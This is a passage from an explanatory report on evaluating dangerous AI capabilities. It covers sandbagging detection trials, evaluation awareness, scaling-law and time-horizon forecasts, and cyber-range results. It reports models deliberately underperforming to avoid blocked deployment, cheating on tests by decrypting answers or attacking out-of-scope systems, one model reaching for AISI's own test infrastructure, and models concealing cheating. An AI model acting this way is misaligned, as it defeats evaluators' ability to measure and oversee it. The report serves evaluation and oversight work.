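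In the first phase, the testers classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three benign models as sandbaggers and missed a real sandbagger, Cedar, which they described as the only model they were confident should be deployed. In the second phase, they classified two correctly. Fine-tuning exposed Cedar and led them to clear one benign model, but they still flagged the other two benign models and dropped their correct suspicion of the second sandbagger, Oak. They ended up flagging one of two sandbaggers and two of three benign models, so a flag was no evidence of sandbagging. The sample is too small to estimate general error rates, and Taylor and colleagues think the rules of the game led the testers to exaggerate their confidence.

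The false alarms show how easily a genuine failure can look suspicious. One benign model was a small model padded with extra layers that did nothing. The testers expected a model of its apparent size to do better, and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%. In another case, an automated reviewer found a benign model's score of 49.9% suspicious because it was so close to half. In an earlier trial game that the same researchers ran with simpler models, the testers caught one of two sandbaggers and flagged no benign models, so performance on easy cases is a poor guide to performance on hard ones.

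Fine-tuning on the tested task was the most useful method. A single correct demonstration raised Cedar's performance above what it reached with its password. The testers ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises, but the researchers later found that it raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Oak's password raised the score by only 13, so much of the gain probably didn't come from hidden ability. One benign model also gained 10 points on a set of hard science questions.

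The false alarms matter less when testers are checking whether a capability is absent, because they only need to find out how well the model can do the task, not whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend training the model on the tested task to remove possible sandbagging, even though this is an unreliable way to detect it. But the password locks in their study, like those in other studies, may have been unusually easy to remove by fine-tuning, and the researchers used only tests with clear right answers.

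Some reports note that the testers used a version of the model that doesn't refuse. This deals with refusals, but the failure of anti-refusal training in this exercise suggests that it doesn't rule out sandbagging.

### Do models sandbag without instructions?

Since the researchers trained the sandbagging models to hold back, the exercise doesn't show how often ordinary models do so. Taylor and colleagues wrote mainly about future systems, and thought that current models probably couldn't evade basic monitoring.

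Some direct evidence comes from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a test in which the model learned that scoring above a certain level would block its deployment. Nobody told it to underperform or gave it a goal. It sandbagged in 1.7% of samples at the end of the training meant to improve its capabilities, and in 10.8% by the time of release. During that training, it reasoned more and more about being in an evaluation. This did not happen in a version of the test where a *low* score would block deployment, which suggests that the incentive mattered.

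Sandbagging at this rate would rarely make a capable model look incapable. If a model that normally solves 60% of tasks deliberately failed 10.8% of its attempts at random, its score would fall only to about 54%. Sandbagging would hide even less of its ability if the model attempted each task several times. The risk is greater if the model holds back mainly on the dangerous questions, because its average score across many subjects could then look normal.

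It is less clear whether models do this in ordinary capability tests, where nobody tells them the consequences of a high score. The same research also used alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In these, o3 said it suspected it was in an alignment test in 2% of samples at first and 20.6% later. On capability tests the rate stayed at zero. But o3 came to reason more about grading and oversight in general on both kinds of test, and a model that knows its developer's safety policy might infer the consequences of a high score without being told.

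The 2026 figures for newer models mostly concern awareness of being tested, and they are hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. Apollo pointed out that the newer model might be less aware of the tests, or its awareness might be less visible.

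Anthropic has raised the same concern about its own models. In its 2026 risk report, described in Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company says that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic also thinks a model could sandbag a dangerous capability test, either on someone's instructions or by its own choice, for example to improve its chances of deployment. This is a possibility rather than a measured rate. The evidence so far supports taking sandbagging seriously as a possible cause of a low score, but not assuming it whenever a model fails.

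### Cheating and false presence

A model can also appear to have a capability it lacks. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* reported cases in which the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online. The model then decrypted the test's answers, so its score on those questions didn't measure its skill at searching.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that cheating is common in its hacking tests. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that the rules forbid or that lies outside the scope of the task. All the models tested tried it at least some of the time without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, one of the five models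 tested. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked computers that weren't the target. When AISI accidentally set an impossible exercise, one model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert.

AISI used another model to look for cheating in the transcripts, and treats the rates it found as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. Asking the models themselves was unreliable, because they didn't consistently acknowledge cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either. AISI therefore also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

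Testers who find cheating must decide how to score it. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 40 succeed honestly, 40 fail honestly and 20 involve cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers discard those attempts. None of the three is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can make a capability seem absent when it is present. Discarding the attempts works only if cheating was unrelated to difficulty, and models may well cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. Hacking tests add a further complication, because breaking into the scoring system can itself demonstrate hacking skill.

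The choice made a large difference when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, here 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

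| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considered none of them a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reader who saw only the 11.3-hour estimate might have thought that the time-horizon test supported the conclusion.

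### What to look for in a report

A report that finds a capability absent should let readers check for each of these problems separately:

- How many attempts ended in a refusal or without a real effort, and did the testers repeat them with a version of the model that doesn't refuse?
- How often did the model voice awareness of the test, and what did it think the test was for? A low rate is reassuring only if the testers could read the model's full reasoning, and even then it may have recognised more tests than it mentioned.
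- Did the score rise after fine-tuning on a few correct demonstrations of the task, and what did the same training do for a benign reference model and a password-locked one?
- How did the testers look for cheating, how much did they find, and what would the score be under each way of counting it?
- Who could block or change the report? METR notes that OpenAI had to review and approve its account of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood the review to cover only confidential information and changed none of its conclusions, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

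## Predicting new abilities from model scale and benchmark scores

Suppose testers have ruled out refusals, sandbagging and cheating, and a model still can't do some dangerous task. The developer's next model will probably be larger or train on more data. To predict whether it will fail too, forecasters mostly start from either the amount of computing used in training or scores on other benchmarks. Their forecasts are least reliable for tasks that no model can do yet.

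### What scaling laws predict well

A model's *loss* is a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, averaged over text it has not seen. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of −ln 0.5 on that token, or about 0.69 nats (the unit of loss). Loss falls in a regular way as developers use more computing. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form of this *scaling law*:

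*L*(*C*) = *c*/*C*^γ + *h*.

Here *C* is the computing used in training, and *h* is the loss that would remain however much computing the developer used. Researchers fit the constants *c*, γ and *h* to models they have already trained. If γ were 0.05, ten times as much computing would cut the part of the loss above *h* by about 11%. A developer can therefore train a few small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

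The loss doesn't show which skills the larger model will have, because it averages over every kind of text. Suppose one token in a million belongs to working attack code, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats to 0.1. The model has gone from very bad to very good at predicting attack code, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.000005 nats. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes errors in forecasts of single skills partly to this averaging and partly to the fact that no one type of curve fits all tasks. It proposes a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, this network did 44% better on average than the usual S-shaped curves.

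### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues described skills that seemed to appear without warning. According to *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), they called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extending a scaling law from the smaller ones. One example was modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that smaller models seemed unable to do it, but accuracy suddenly began to rise once training passed about 10²² arithmetic operations. If dangerous skills appear in the same way, a score of zero today is very weak evidence that the next model will lack them.

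Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that the jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows how this can happen. Suppose a model of size *s* has a hidden score that rises steadily,

*z* = *a* log *s* + *b*,

and the benchmark reports only whether *z* is above a pass mark. If the pass mark is 50 and four successive models have hidden scores of 36, 41, 46 and 51, the benchmark reports three failures and then a success. Nothing unusual happened between the third model and the fourth. *Agentic Large Language Models* reproduces a comparison by Schaeffer and colleagues in which sharp jumps in accuracy became smooth, predictable curves under a smoother measure of the same performance.

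### A task with 32 steps

Long tasks produce the same effect without an explicit pass mark. Suppose an attack requires 32 steps and a model completes each with probability *p*. If the steps are independent, the model completes the whole attack with probability *p*³². The last column of the table assumes that an attempt ends at the first failed step.

| Success rate per step | Success on the whole task | Chance that ten attempts all fail | Average steps completed per attempt |
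|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 99% | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.4% | 71% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 19% | 12% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 52% | 0.06% | 23.3 |

If the four rows were successive models and testers gave each one ten attempts, they would very probably record no successes for the first model and probably none for the second. The third would most likely succeed at least once, and the fourth about half the time. Readers who saw only these results might conclude that the third model had gained a new ability, although the success rate per step rose only from 90% to 95%.

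Partial scores would have given an earlier warning. The first two models may both score zero, but the second gets more than twice as far on average. Its ten attempts contain about 97 steps, of which about ten fail, so testers could estimate its success rate per step to within about six percentage points. That implies a success rate on the whole task of between 0.4% and 27%. The range is wide, but it shows that the model's success rate is above zero and that a modest improvement could make the attack practical.

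These figures depend heavily on the assumption that steps succeed or fail independently. Suppose the model starts half of its attempts with a good plan and completes 99% of the steps in those, but starts the other half with a bad plan and completes only 81%. The average is still 90%, but the model completes the whole task 36% of the time instead of 3.4%, because nearly all its successes come from the attempts with a good plan. The estimate can also be too high, as in the earlier self-replication example, where the model always failed one step. Testers using the formula should check whether failures cluster in certain attempts or at certain steps. Even when they don't, *p*³² is better for explaining how a jump can arise than for predicting the exact success rate.

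### Jumps that survive a change of scoring

An abrupt change in ability can be harmful even if a smoother measure shows gradual progress. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the outcomes people care about in practice are often all-or-nothing, as with a completed attack. They also found that smoother scoring doesn't always remove the jump. When they scored models on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, by the probability given to the right answer, performance still stayed flat at first and then began to rise.

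Part of the problem may be that researchers plotted performance against model size instead of loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites several studies in which models of different sizes did about equally well on tasks at the same loss. One of these, by Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024), treats abilities as emerging when the loss falls below a certain level. A small model trained on more text can reach that level too, so a skill missing from today's models may first appear in one that is no larger.

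*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) offers an explanation based on chance. Researchers usually train only one model of each size because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead trained small models to do addition using hundreds of random seeds, which set a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on adding 40-digit numbers.

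At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, with some adding the longer numbers well, others doing badly, and few in between. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually, except for an abrupt initial rise at the smallest size that could learn the skill. Someone who trained only one model of each size could have seen either a steady improvement or a sudden jump, depending on luck. The two groups remained distinct when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure based on the model's worst loss on any token of the answer.

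They found a similar split in a language model with about half a billion parameters. They randomly reset its last layers 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies scored near zero because they couldn't answer in the required format, while others scored 25% (the rate for guessing) or more. All copies of a model three times as large reached at least roughly the guessing rate. The sudden improvement was largely in the ability to answer in the right format, which is much less alarming than sudden knowledge of the subjects.

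If chance plays the same role in large models, a skill missing from one model could appear in the next even if the next is no larger. Suppose one training run in five at a given size produces some skill. A developer who trains only one model then has an 80% chance of finding the skill missing. Nobody can afford to train a leading model 80 times, so it is unknown how much such models vary from run to run.

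By late 2026, researchers had narrowed the dispute but not settled it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review published in November 2026, concludes that the choice of scoring method explains some reported jumps in ability but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in losses on individual examples and in the internal activity of single models during training. According to the review, researchers still don't know which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

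When a model scores zero on a task, a rising partial score is a good reason to expect the skill soon, while a flat one is only weak evidence that the skill will remain absent. One way to get a finer score is PassUntil, a method by Shengding Hu and colleagues (2024) that samples answers until one is correct, which distinguishes a success rate of one in 10,000 from zero. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that the method made the chance of solving individual problems predictable from small models.

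### Fine-tuning small models to predict larger ones

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when later models will start to beat chance on a task if every available model scores no better than chance. They found that fine-tuning on the task makes performance rise above chance at a higher loss, meaning in a weaker model, than it otherwise would. With more fine-tuning examples, the rise began in even weaker models.

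They turned this into a forecast by fine-tuning small models on different numbers of examples and recording the loss at which performance began to rise. They then extended the pattern back to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. If *L* is the model's loss and *D* the number of fine-tuning examples, they assume that

performance = *A* max(*E*(*D*) − *L*, 0) + *B*, with *E*(*D*) = *k*(log *D*)^α + *C*.

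Performance stays at the floor *B* until the loss falls to *E*(*D*), then rises linearly as the loss falls further. The other letters are constants the researchers fit to the results, including *C*, which does not stand for the amount of computing here.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in training, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the forecast met their standard for success by falling within 0.1 nats of the loss at which larger models began to improve. To find out how far ahead the method worked, they repeated the exercise without the stronger versions of the small model. The method could forecast ahead by a factor of up to 4.3 in computing on MMLU, 3.9 on school mathematics problems, 2.3 on judging grammar and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. Forecasts further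 ahead failed, some by a wide margin.

By comparison, Snell and colleagues cite OpenAI forecasts that reached 1,000 times ahead for tasks where existing models already had some success. Extending a curve that has begun to rise is much easier than predicting when a flat one will start to rise.

They also tried the method on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of them. They forecast that performance would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of about 250 to 500 billion, but there was no larger LLaMA 2 model to check this on.

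A company that follows the worked decision rule from earlier already has part of what this method needs, but would have to repeat the procedure on several weaker versions of its model. Like other fine-tuning tests, the method depends on good training examples. Snell and colleagues add that fine-tuning may be less informative for agents, which must combine many skills at once.

### Forecasting from other benchmark scores

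Training a series of models is expensive, so Ruan and colleagues used models that others had already trained. They collected standard benchmark scores for 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes. Models that scored well on one benchmark tended to score well on the others. A single combined score, roughly a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such scores accounted for about 97%. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming.

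Within each model family, the general score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Some families gained more ability than others from the same compute, but the researchers assumed that models with equal combined scores would do equally well on a new task. This let them use models from every family to fit one S-shaped curve that predicts success on that task from the combined scores.

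Ruan and colleagues tested this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The curves, fitted only to weaker models, accurately predicted how stronger ones would do. With many models on the graph, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. They suggest that earlier studies saw jumps partly because those studies had only about five models spread over a huge range of sizes. They published their forecasts in May 2024 and checked them against 20 newer models that September. The forecasts held up well, even for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

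The study is good evidence against the idea that emergent skills are unpredictable in principle. It is less helpful for a task that no model can do. Most of its curves included some weaker models that scored slightly above chance, and those few successes help show where performance rises. If every model scores exactly zero, many curves fit the data equally well, including one that never rises.

The method can also forecast how models will do as agents. Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's overall score on two sets of agent tasks from the results of models that scored much lower. However, the test covered only two strong models on one set of tasks and one strong model on the other.

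Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting the best score that any model would reach on a benchmark. Each method started from either the amount of computing used to train a model or its release date. It then predicted the benchmark score directly, or first predicted a general measure of ability, which was either a combined benchmark score, as in Ruan and colleagues' work, or a rating based on users' preferences between pairs of answers. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) on later models, in percentage points.

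| Intermediate step | Starting from computing | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| User-preference rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

An error of eight percentage points hardly matters when the forecast is 60%, but when the forecast is 2%, a model that seems unable to do the task could in fact succeed one time in ten. The tests were also short, with some covering only two months.

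Elicitation added more uncertainty than the choice of method. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a January 2026 score on SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, of 54% with a simple scaffold and 87% with the best available elicitation. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, both from 2025, scored about 75%, which is between the two forecasts.

### From benchmark scores to uplift

For misuse, the score that matters is often how much a model helps a person. Trials with people can take months, and by the time they finish, developers may have released several new versions. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose filling the gaps with a regression, a formula fitted to past results. They define uplift *U* as people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it, and would estimate it from benchmark scores:

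*U* ≈ β₁*B*₁ + β₂*B*₂ + … + β*ₙ*B*ₙ*.

Each *B* is a benchmark score, and each β is a weight learned from earlier trials. For biology, the benchmarks might include advanced biology exams and a test of how reliably the model follows instructions. Developers could then estimate the uplift of each minor version without running a new trial every time. They would still run trials as spot checks and whenever the estimate passed a set limit.

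Vaccaro and colleagues don't report fitting this formula, and it would be hard to fit now. Their review of public trials on harmful tasks contains only nine uplift ratios, from studies that differ in tasks, scoring and participants. Results vary even between similar tests. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic gave an uplift of 2.1 for people drafting plans to acquire bioweapons, but in its next report it gave 1.5 for the same model on that kind of task. With only nine data points, a formula that includes several benchmarks could fit past results well by chance and still predict badly.

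The ratio also fails in the most worrying case, when nobody can do a task without the model and some people can with it. *U* is then infinite, and the regression can't use it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a separate warning sign that a model has given people an entirely new ability. A formula fitted to ordinary ratios like 1.3 and 2.5 can't predict when that will happen.

### How often these forecasts fail

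Studies that present a forecasting method tend to show it working. Lourie and colleagues reviewed 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on 18 of them (39%), performance followed a simple, predictable trend as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

Small changes in an experiment could also change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, models improved smoothly in one research group's experiments but not in another's, where the questions had fewer answer choices. On BoolQ, a reading test, one group's models showed no trend, apparently because their losses were too similar, but a trend appeared in data from a wider range of models. A flat line across three or four similar models may therefore only mean that the range is too narrow.

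The 39% comes from ordinary language tasks in one setup, so it isn't the chance that a forecast about hacking will be right. Lourie and colleagues also expect that better techniques may overcome some of the problems. Later in 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reported that a simple law linking the amount of computing used in training directly to benchmark accuracy worked well. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) suggests how both results can be true. Accuracy often follows a simple curve in controlled experiments, but forecasts of task performance in general have been much less reliable than forecasts of loss. A developer who keeps the same data and training method can probably predict its next model's score on a familiar benchmark, while an outsider has much less evidence for predicting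 a new skill in another company's model.

### When the training method changes

A curve fitted to model size predicts how a larger model would perform if its developers trained it in the same way. But developers keep changing their methods. *Prescriptive Scaling* notes that post-training can change a model's performance substantially without any change in the computing used for the first training run. A curve of performance against that computing wouldn't predict the resulting improvement.

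In the 32-step task, a new training method that cuts the error rate per step from 10% to 5% raises success on the whole task from 3.4% to 19%, at the same model size. Pimpale and colleagues warned that a new training method might also lead to faster progress than they had forecast. They had fitted their forecasts mostly to models that improved through larger first training runs, whereas OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was trained to reason at length before answering.

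A new scaffold can have a similar effect. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. With a scaffold from another project, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. A forecast based on model size could not have predicted this change, because the model's size stayed the same.

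Forecasts based on benchmark scores should be somewhat more reliable than those based on model scale. If a new method makes a model better at everything, its benchmark scores rise, and so does the forecast. But the forecast will be too low if the method improves the dangerous skill more than it improves the benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues tested mainly simple prompts and basic scaffolds, and left fine-tuning and heavy use of computing power during answering to later work.

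Curves fitted to older models probably underestimate the next model more often than they overestimate it, because developers adopt new methods that improve performance. New methods can also make warning signs fail. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that a single advance could bring a precursor capability and the dangerous one at the same time, leaving no time to react.

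### Limits built into the design

Some researchers argue that language models lack certain abilities because of their architecture (the way the network is built) or what developers train them to do. If so, larger models built and trained the same way would lack them too. Unlike the other methods, this explanation would give a reason to expect the cause of the failure to persist.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, has argued that errors accumulate in models that write one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*, which approaches zero as answers get longer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the kind of examples they trained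 on. He thought they would need to be combined with systems that manipulate symbols by rules.

Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments provide some evidence for limits of this kind. Models with a single layer were perfect at adding numbers of familiar length but never learned to add numbers longer than those in their training data, however wide the researchers made that layer. Some models with three layers did learn it, so the limit did not apply to the whole type of network, though anyone who had studied only one-layer models could easily have concluded that it did.

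LeCun's formula is the same as the one for the 32-step task, and it has the same weakness of assuming that errors are independent and that the model can't repair them. But models have completed hacking tasks that took millions of tokens. Under the formula, a model could complete a one-million-token task half the time only by averaging no more than one fatal error per 1.4 million tokens. It seems more likely that models make many mistakes and correct most of them. LeCun's argument fits older models better, since they often failed to recover from their errors.

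Even a real limit on the network may not limit the system around it. A model that can't reliably multiply long numbers can write a program to do so, and a scaffold can store information the model would otherwise lose. Developers can also change the architecture or the training objective. A new architecture could invalidate the statistical forecasts too, since Snell and colleagues caution that theirs may not carry over to models with a different architecture.

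An argument from design can support a finding about later models only if it identifies something the whole system, including its tools, can't do. It must also show that the harm requires that ability and give a reason to expect developers to keep the design. Arguments about some narrow systems meet this standard. A program that takes an X-ray and returns one of ten diagnoses can't write a deceptive email, and neither can a larger version limited to the same ten outputs. Neither LeCun's argument nor Marcus's comes close to meeting the standard for a general-purpose language model that can run programs and search the internet.

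## Estimating how long an absence will last

Forecasts based on model scale or benchmark scores predict what a better model will be able to do, but usually not when. Anyone deciding how long to rely on a finding that a capability is absent needs to estimate how many months the finding will hold. The most common method is to measure the length of the longest tasks leading models can complete, see how fast that length has grown, and estimate when it will reach the length of the dangerous task.

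### From a time horizon to a number of months

To estimate a model's time horizon, testers need many tasks of different lengths. They time experts on each task, or ask experts to estimate the time, then run the model on all of them and fit a curve to its success rate. A common choice is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*H*₅₀)^β].

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, *H*₅₀ is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

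Suppose the horizon is now *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months. After *T* months it will be *H*₀ × 2^(*T*/*d*). Setting this equal to *H**, the length of the dangerous task, and solving for *T* gives

*T* = *d* × log₂(*H**/*H*₀).

If leading models have a horizon of 1.5 hours and the dangerous task takes an expert 20 hours, the horizon has to grow about 13-fold, or 3.7 doublings. That takes about 30 months if it doubles every 8 months, 18 months if it doubles every 4.7, and 15 months if it doubles every 4.

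The formula assumes that the horizon keeps growing at the same rate and that the dangerous task resembles the test tasks in everything but length. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) calls time horizons inexact predictors, because models struggle with some tasks that take people little time and easily complete others that people find hard.

### How far the inputs can move the answer

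The estimated wait is proportional to the doubling time *d*, so halving *d* halves the wait. Errors in the two task lengths matter less, since a factor-of-two error in either shifts the estimate by only one doubling time. But the inputs can easily be wrong by more than a factor of two.

| Change to the inputs | Estimated wait (months) |
|---|---|
| None (1.5 hours now, 20 hours needed, doubling every 4.7 months) | 18 |
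| The horizon doubles every 8 months | 30 |
| The horizon doubles every 4 months | 15 |
| The task would take an expert 40 hours | 22 |
| The task would take an expert 10 hours | 13 |
| Success half the time is enough, and the 50% horizon is 6 hours | 8 |
| A larger token budget raises the current horizon to 10.5 hours | 4 |

The 8-month wait in the table is calculated by treating the original 1.5 hours as an 80% horizon. If β is 1, a model's 50% horizon is four times its 80% horizon, so accepting a 50% success rate shortens the wait by two doublings, or about nine months. In general, it shortens the wait by 2*d*/β. AISI's November 2025 estimate gave the same doubling time for both success rates, so the two horizons were growing at the same rate, but the 50% horizon would still reach 20 hours first. An attacker who can try repeatedly may need a success rate well below 50%.

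The 4-month wait assumes the sevenfold gain that AISI found with a larger token budget. Scoring decisions can matter even more. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed at least 24-fold depending on how METR scored cheating. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, that gap is equivalent to more than 19 months of progress.

A test can also be too easy to measure a model's horizon. The longest task in AISI's set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 completed five of those six on every attempt, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six. If a model never fails the longest tasks, testers can't see where its success rate begins to fall, so they can only set a lower limit on its horizon. If that limit is 12 hours and the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a 20-hour task is at most 3.5 months away, and the model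 may be able to do it already.

AISI keeps the low token cap partly because success rates without it are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The cap makes models comparable over time, but anyone who puts the capped horizon into the formula will overestimate how long the absence will last.

### A trend that sped up twice

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon for hacking tasks was doubling every eight months. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology repeated the figure in December, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. In the example above, this change would have cut the wait from 30 months to 18, even if the models' current horizon had stayed the same. In April, Claude Mythos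 Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said in May that it was unclear whether the two models marked a new, faster trend or an isolated break from the old one.

AISI had tested the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would give a wait of 15 to 19 months in the example. The real uncertainty is much wider, because the test measures only how much the estimate depends on which past models are in the data and doesn't account for a change in the trend itself.

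AISI calculated a similar doubling time from METR's measurements of a separate set of software tasks. It was 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The agreement makes it less likely that the rate is an accident of AISI's choice of tasks. However, software engineering and hacking overlap, and the leading models come from the same few companies, so a new training method could easily change both trends at once.

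How long the tasks take experts is also uncertain. AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks. If experts systematically overestimate the time that long tasks take, AISI will overstate the horizons of recent models.

### "The Last Ones"

A real test of the formula needs a task that models could not do at the time of the forecast but could do later. AISI has such a task in The Last Ones, a *cyber range*, which is a simulated network that testers build for a model to attack. The model starts with access to a fictional company's network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, ending with the theft of data. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI deliberately put weaknesses in the network, and nobody defends it.

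Progress on the range looked gradual at first. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. The best single run, with a larger budget, completed 22. A straight line through the two averages would have reached 32 steps after another four years, and an exponential curve after about one year.

Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in April 2026, two months after the release of Opus 4.6. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), it was the first model to do so and succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 then completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts according to Axios, or 3 of 10 according to AISI's later figures.

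The formula does no better with the obvious inputs. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Growing from 16 minutes to 20 hours takes 6.2 doublings. A model would therefore reach 20 hours in late 2029 if each doubling took eight months, or in early 2028 if each took 4.7 months. Mythos Preview completed the range about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 came out.

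Much of this error comes from a mismatch in test conditions. The 16 minutes is for an 80% success rate with 2.5 million tokens, while Mythos Preview succeeded 30% of the time with up to 100 million. If β is 1, a model's 30% horizon is about nine times its 80% horizon, which gives 2.5 hours for Sonnet 4.5. If a larger budget multiplies this by seven, the horizon is over 17 hours and the formula predicts a wait of only one or two months. This overcorrects, because the sevenfold gain comes from newer models that make better use of extra tokens. Sonnet 4.5 was also not the strongest model at hacking, so even the first calculation started too low. Still, the mismatch probably caused more of the error than the doubling time did. Anyone using the formula should therefore first estimate the horizon at the success rate and token budget an attacker would have.

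AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had failed to complete it, getting stuck on the ordinary IT sections. By May, a newer version of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. AISI points out that large gains don't always require a new release. A finding about "Mythos Preview" could therefore become outdated within weeks without the model's name changing.

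The models' success on The Last Ones also has limits as evidence, because the range had no active defenders and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once someone had gained access.

### Zero Energy

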